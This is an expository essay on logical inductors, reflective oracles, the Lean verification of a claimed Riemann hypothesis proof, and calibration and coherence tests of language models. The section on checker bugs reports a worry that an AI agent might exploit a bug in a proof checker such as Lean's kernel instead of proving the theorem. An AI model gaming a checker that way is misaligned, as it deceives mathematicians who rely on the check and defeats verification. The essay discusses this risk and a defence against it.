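Each day's price is still an exact fraction, so each Lₙ is either true or false, and a slower program can find out which. But on day n, traders cannot reliably tell which side of 50 cents the price will fall on. If we replace 50 cents with 80 in the definition, the price tends to 80 cents, and the share of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%.

The price of "not Lₙ" also tends to 50 cents, so the market's prices do not converge to Caie's pair of credences. At prices of 50 cents for Lₙ and a dollar for "not Lₙ", a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.50 and owe only $1. Caie's test rewards a reasoner for choosing a credence that makes L false, but traders get no such reward because they profit only from differences between price and payoff.

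### What an inductor expects of its later self

Three groups of theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues describe an inductor's credences about its own present and future prices. All concern lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can generate.

**Introspection.** On day n, the inductor assigns a credence to the sentence "today's price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.8". This credence is close to 1 if the price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if the price is outside the range by more than that margin. The margin and the credence's distance from 1 or 0 both shrink to zero as n grows. This resembles the reflection principle, but it holds for prices that a program can compute. There is no guarantee within the margin, so sentences like Lₙ are consistent with this result.

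**No expected net update.** Let f(n) be a later day. Today's price of φₙ tends to agree with the price that the inductor expects on that day:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)).

The inductor calculates a quantity's expected value by averaging its credences that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. If it assigns equal probability to future prices of 0.9 and 0.3, today's price should be about 0.6. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues require the same of heuristic estimators and call this property iterated estimation.

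**Self-trust.** The inductor's credence in φₙ today, conditional on its price for φₙ being above p on day f(n), is at least about p. Suppose it has credence 0.2 in a conjecture today, and credence 0.1 that next year's price will be above 0.95. Its credence that the price will be that high and the conjecture is true must then be at least about 0.095. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the inductor is never certain that its future beliefs are true. It only expects the frequency with which they are true to roughly match their prices.

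The exact form of the self-trust theorem replaces "the price will be above p" with a quantity that is 0 up to p and rises gradually to 1 just above it. Without this change the theorem would be false. For example, let φₙ be "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If this price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor gives a credence near 0 to φₙ and a price of at least 0.5 occurring together. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φₙ a credence of roughly 0.5. The inductor can therefore be more accurate than its later prices about paradoxical sentences and still trust those prices for other sentences.

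Like an inductor's other properties, these hold in the limit, with no bound on how long they take to emerge. Garrabrant and colleagues note that whether an inductor has accurate credences about its price for a given sentence depends on whether it has already noticed the connection. This is a serious gap for self-trust in unlikely events. If the inductor has a credence of 0.001 that its future price will be above 0.95, and the error is still 0.01, the theorem doesn't constrain what it should believe given a price that high.

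As with the bank run, resistance to bettors does not determine which of several self-consistent forecasts a reasoner should make about a self-fulfilling sentence. One example is "today's price of this sentence is above 50 cents". A price near a dollar makes it true and a price near zero makes it false, and traders could not gain much from either.

### Predictors that can model themselves

A reasoner among others like itself also has to predict what they will do, while they may be predicting what it will do. Solomonoff induction, a classic theory of ideal prediction, makes this mutual prediction impossible. It averages the forecasts of all programs of a certain kind, giving more weight to shorter ones, but its own forecasts are harder to compute than theirs. When two such predictors face each other, each may therefore lack a correct hypothesis about the other.

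Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and coauthors introduced in 2015, avoid this problem. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. A reflective oracle can be asked whether program T outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if T uses random numbers and consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

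Suppose T queries an oracle about whether T will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, T would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

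In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a predictor that belongs to the class of hypotheses it averages over. Such a predictor can learn rules that cover only part of what it observes. Suppose that every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, although a normalised version succeeds. The reflective predictor can learn it because its class contains a hypothesis that applies the rule to the repeated bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others.

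Under the logarithmic score, such a hypothesis can outperform the predictor by a total of at most (K + C) ln 2, where K is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis in terms of the predictor's forecasts, and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the predictor can give the repeated bits a probability of 1/2 at most 100 times, however long the sequence. Kusum uses the same comparison to derive a calibration guarantee that holds for every sequence.

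The corresponding problem in game theory is the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players learn to predict one another if each gives some credence to the others' actual strategies. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to construct such a class that includes every computable strategy.

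When such players repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so anyone with a predictable strategy loses. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random. A player that maximises expected reward has no reason to randomise, but it can ask the oracle which option is better, and the oracle may answer at random when the options are equally good. Wyeth and colleagues also cover games whose rules the players don't know, where the players use Thompson sampling. Each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

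*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. A world containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts with a higher credence in it. The agent's own choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to choose as it does, and cooperates. This conclusion also requires evidential decision theory, which counts what an action is evidence for as well as what it causes. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and would recommend defection to an agent with the same credences.

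No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any given question. We could then write a program T that calculates this probability for the question "does T output 1 with a probability above 1/2?", outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. T involves no chance, so it always gives the same output. If the output is 1, the oracle must answer yes, so the result is at least 0.9 and T outputs 0, which is a contradiction. If the output is 0, the oracle must answer no, so the result is at most 0.1 and T outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. T could consult the real oracle without contradiction, because it would receive only a single random answer, not the probability of that answer.

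| Construction | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| FairBot with a limit on proof length | compute it |
| Daily prices of a logical inductor | compute them |
| Limiting prices of a logical inductor | approach them in the limit |
| Credences that satisfy the reflection principle | not compute them to a chosen accuracy |
| Suitably chosen reflective oracles | approach them in the limit |
| Kusum's predictor and the players of Wyeth and colleagues, with such an oracle | approach them in the limit |

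Two programs that consult the current approximation of an oracle may therefore get wrong answers about both programs. They have no general way to find out how long they must wait for reliable answers.

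## How do current AI systems measure up on proofs, code and themselves?

To score credences in mathematical claims, we have to know which are true. Human readers used to check the proofs, but language models (the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents) now write proofs that run to millions of lines, so mathematicians leave much of the checking to another kind of program.

### A deductive process in daily use

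Lean is a language for writing formal proofs, which a machine can check step by step (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A small program called the kernel checks them. Human experts vet Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

Lean and Mathlib work much like the deductive process of Garrabrant and colleagues. The list of accepted theorems grows, and anyone with a computer can check an entry without understanding it. But the standard process goes through proofs in order of length, while Lean's users choose what to prove. A reasoner that learns from Mathlib therefore sees only theorems that people chose to prove, and Demski's troll example illustrates how such a selection can mislead.

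The Riemann hypothesis is the most striking example of what this process can settle. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the primes are spread out, and the hypothesis is that all of them have real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal version of this statement 16 months before there was a proof, so nobody could have tailored the wording to the proof.

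On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof found with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
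2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Could a bug in the checker have let a false proof through? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind them and found no errors. That kernel took less than half an hour to check the whole exported proof on the computer that Sutherland (2026) used for *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

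The fourth question became urgent during 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked.

Using several checkers protects only against mistakes they don't all share. Suppose each of three checkers has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a certain faulty proof. If their bugs are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if the logic they all implement has a one in 100,000 chance of being flawed, this shared risk is 10,000 times larger. Breitner's checker, con-leche, addresses the shared risk with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

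### A proof of what?

Certainty that a formal statement is true doesn't guarantee that it means what somebody intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false, because Lean's whole numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An attempt to prove the theorem would expose this mistake, since no proof of a false statement should compile. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, Fermat's argument for the fourth power would prove the statement. *Math for AI safety* gives this as an example of how an AI proof tool can fail by correctly proving a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

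The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an explorable map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain everything the proof claims. Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the exceptional groups in the catalogue are defined correctly. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, such as leaving a group out, but not against errors that would make it too weak.

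Sometimes the code omits the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. So a reader who knows only that one of these papers has Lean code should have a credence of about 0.87 that the code states the main theorem.

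A formal proof may also leave people without an explanation. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide had reached 265 pages two days later, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it does not prove. Mathematicians can be nearly certain of the Riemann hypothesis from the checks alone, but they have to understand the proof to judge whether the same method could settle a related conjecture.

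### Calibration on mathematics and code

To test a language model's calibration, researchers ask it questions and have it state its credence that each answer is correct. They group the answers by stated credence, measure the gap between the average credence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect calibration score by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Similarly, someone who gives every digit of π a credence of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated.

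Developers train models on mathematics and code by rewarding correct answers, which a program can check. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), this makes models systematically overconfident. On code, their stated credences cluster around the same few values whether their answers are right or wrong, even in models trained for calibration. The paper attributes this partly to having models write their credence as text, because training can then use the calibration score only as a single reward. Its own method, CREDO, reads out the credence in a form that lets training adjust the network directly. On both mathematics and code, CREDO achieved the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

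Strong models are difficult to test because they make so few mistakes. If a model solves 990 of 1,000 problems, only ten errors are left for checking whether it has lower credence in its wrong answers. For this reason, *DirEAG* (2026), which used three sets of arithmetic problems, tested only moderately large open models. A high credence may also reflect memory instead of reasoning if the problem and its solution were in the model's training data. Testers can avoid this contamination by writing new programs and asking the model what they output.

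Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can make models more overconfident, but their evidence is weak. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with four limits on reasoning length. They report a calibration error that falls from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, but also an average credence that exceeds accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. These results cannot both be right, because the calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average credence and accuracy.

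Written proofs require a different test because they have no final answer to check. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges labelled model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and marked fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. The claim that a proof is correct is therefore definite enough for a reasoner to assign it a credence.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on proofs by 14 models. The grader's and experts' average grades for each model had a correlation of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct solutions that were unconventional. Averages can hide such mistakes because grades that are too high offset grades that are too low. So the grader may rank models well but still be unreliable on individual proofs.

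*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) addresses single verdicts, though in automated assessment more generally. It compares three measures of a grader's credence: the credence it states, how often its repeated verdicts agree, and the probability it assigns to the words "yes" and "no". The stated credences were the best calibrated, but credences clustered heavily at high values. Anyone who sends doubtful cases to a human therefore has to choose the cut-off separately for each model.

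*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that even then, a cut-off chosen under one prompt may not hold under another.

### Forecasting one's own success

A model can also state a credence before it attempts a problem, and *CALIBER* (2026) treats this separately from its credence in the finished answer. If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, its credence beforehand that it will succeed should be 0.7. After an attempt, its credence should move towards 1 or 0 if it can tell from its reasoning whether the attempt worked.

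*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested the first kind of credence on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Models stated the probability that they would succeed at each task and then attempted it separately. All the models either lacked a reasoning stage or had it switched off, because otherwise they could have solved the task before forecasting.

Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident than older ones, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) cites related findings that confidence often stays high when accuracy drops on unfamiliar tasks.

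These are credences about the model's own future outputs, but the self-trust theorems for logical inductors hold only in the limit and give no reason to expect a particular model to be accurate today.

The study of Python tasks also found that models' decisions were roughly rational given the odds they stated, so overestimates led to bad decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), by contrast, found that the models it tested could often state their uncertainty accurately but did not act on it, even when mistakes carried severe penalties.

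Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero. Answering is worthwhile only with a credence above 0.9. If a model states a credence of 0.6 and answers anyway, its expected score at that credence is minus three. Its choice to answer fits a credence of at least 0.9, not the 0.6 it stated. A calibration test on stated credences is therefore of little use for predicting how such a model will behave.

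### Can anyone make a sure profit?

Coherence tests need no answer key because they only compare a model's credences with one another. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr began this line of work in 2023 with *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent probabilities for future events and their negations. They also tested a chess engine, which sometimes gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. The rules of chess determine the result of best play, so the chess test was a test of credences about logical facts.

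Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They ran most of their models on 5,000 sets of related questions about world events. For each set, they calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from a market maker that started with the model's credences as its prices. For credences p in a claim and q in its negation, the sure profit in dollars is

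−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 1 cent, which was the threshold for failing a check. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but the profit is almost 6 cents because this market maker penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

Models that did better on these checks also tended to forecast more accurately. For some checks on conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the rules the researchers optimised it for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

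This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, by which moving to the nearest coherent credences always improves the Brier score. The theorem concerns the total score over all the claims and does not guarantee more correct verdicts. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.55 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.375, improves the total Brier score from 0.84 to 0.78. But it also moves the first credence below one half, so the model is now wrong about the claim in both wordings instead of one.

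Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities that the next day's return would fall within certain ranges. Each question was asked in a separate session. In one case a model gave 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to a range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each part and sells a third of a share in the combination makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens.

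The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate too, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on the prompt. Most irrelevant notes in the prompt made it less coherent, including a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The worst notes, such as a user's uninformed guess of 70%, raised the sure profit about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers barely helped, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model can apparently make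 its credences coherent when it gets the related questions together, much as the people with fragmented minds in Elga and Rayo's account can combine facts once they attend to them.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes that such bets can reveal. A model may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, give an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, or give probabilities that don't add up correctly.

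### Different wordings, different prices

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies the idea of a bounded bettor to models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its bettors can combine only a few claims at a time, whereas those of Garrabrant and colleagues have limited computing time. They bet on claims about such things as capitals, mountain heights and invented objects, and exploit the models' mistakes about negation, conjunction or chains of comparisons.

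Within a single question format, the median sure profit was at most 2.4 cents per dollar, and for the largest model it was almost zero. But that model was nearly certain about almost everything. If a model always assigns probability 1 to either a claim or its negation and 0 to the other, nobody can make a sure profit by betting on the pair, even if all the model's answers are wrong.

Dragonevskiy asked the same questions in Russian with yes or no answers and in English with true or false answers, then bet on the differences between the resulting credences. The average profit was 6.4 cents per dollar for the largest model. Its credences were most inconsistent for mountain heights and river lengths, and almost perfectly coherent for capitals.

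The way language models learn may be partly responsible. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A perfect predictor of this text might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. Both are correct predictions of what the author will write. But if a user's choice of style has nothing to do with whether the claim is true, a bettor can use the second style to buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents, use the first to sell the same bet for 70, and keep 40 cents either way. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the difference.

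Dragonevskiy then trained a small model with a penalty for losing to such bettors. In two of four runs, the model became more coherent by giving credences that no longer tracked the truth, such as 0.5 for everything. A second experiment added the Brier score on claims with known answers. The median loss on negations was 0.15 cents per dollar, compared with 28 cents for models trained only on the task, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83%. Two of the ten runs missed the stability target.

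| Experiment | What the claims are about | Can computation alone settle them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr | Chess positions | Yes, in principle |
| Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr | Future events | No |
| Paleka and colleagues | Future events | No |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Stock returns | No |
| Dragonevskiy | Geography and invented cases | No, though logic connects the claims |

A similar test for mathematics would be easy to build. The slow program from the discussion of logical inductors always outputs 0, 1 or 2. A tester could ask a model for its credence in each output, using a separate session each time, and check whether the three credences add up to 1.

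### Do credences drift as a model reasons?

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators should not expect their credences to move in a particular direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turn this requirement into a test for language models in *Martingale Score*. They record a model's credence before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line that uses the earlier credence to predict the change. The score is the slope of the line. With a score of 0.1, a credence of 0.8 rises on average by 0.05 more than a credence of 0.3 does.

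A sound reasoner's score should be close to zero, while a positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for debates about values. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the models' reasoning gave them unwarranted confidence in their initial opinions.

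He and colleagues had another model infer the credences from the text instead of asking for them directly. This adds noise, which *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) identifies as a source of bias in the score. If the first credence is estimated too high by chance, the measured change that follows is too small. Such random errors lower the score, so they can't explain the positive results.

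None of these questions was mathematical. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) comes closer. In its experiment, the model OLMO-3.1-32B produced a series of thoughts and answers for school mathematics problems and difficult science questions. Its reasoning shifted considerably in the first few steps and then became more consistent. But the experiment measured the similarity of the reasoning texts, and a model can change its argument without changing its credence.

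A positive score would also be harder to interpret in mathematics. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.6 in each true claim and 0.4 in each false one, and reasoning moves these to 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 3, far above any that He and colleagues found. Yet the reasoning has worked well, and the only fault is that the first credences were too cautious. To distinguish this from stubbornness, a tester would also have to check the final credences against the correct answers.
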